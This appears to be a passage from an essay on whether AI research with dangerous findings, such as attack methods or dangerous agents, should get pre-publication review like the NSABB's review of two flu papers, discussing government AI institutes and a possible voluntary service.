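AI has no equivalent of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US health department convened to read the two flu papers in confidence and advise on them in public. The department passed on the board's recommendations only if it accepted them, and the authors and journals could then refuse to follow them. The board had no power to fine them or block the papers. Its advice carried weight mainly because the government had funded both studies and two prominent journals were willing to cooperate.

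An AI board would have less influence over publication. Palisade and Anthropic don't need a journal to reach readers, and many teams don't need a federal grant. If such a team ignored the board's advice, it might lose some goodwill, or a conference might reject its paper, but it could still post the code right away. The board might not even know about the paper, since it would depend on authors or reviewers to send it in.

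Government AI institutes are the obvious place for outside researchers to have a paper reviewed before publication. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have staff who test models for dangerous abilities, often in cooperation with developers. But neither seems to offer such a review. The Toronto team consulted Canadian officials, but there seems to be no standing procedure for other teams to use.

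A voluntary review service could still be useful. Most researchers who build a dangerous agent don't want to help criminals, and a small team may not know what an attacker would find valuable. The service would have to be quicker than the NSABB, which took more than five months to settle its advice on the flu papers. It would also need to protect the drafts. A government institute might be tempted to keep a useful attack method for its country's intelligence services, so researchers would want a written promise about who could see their work.
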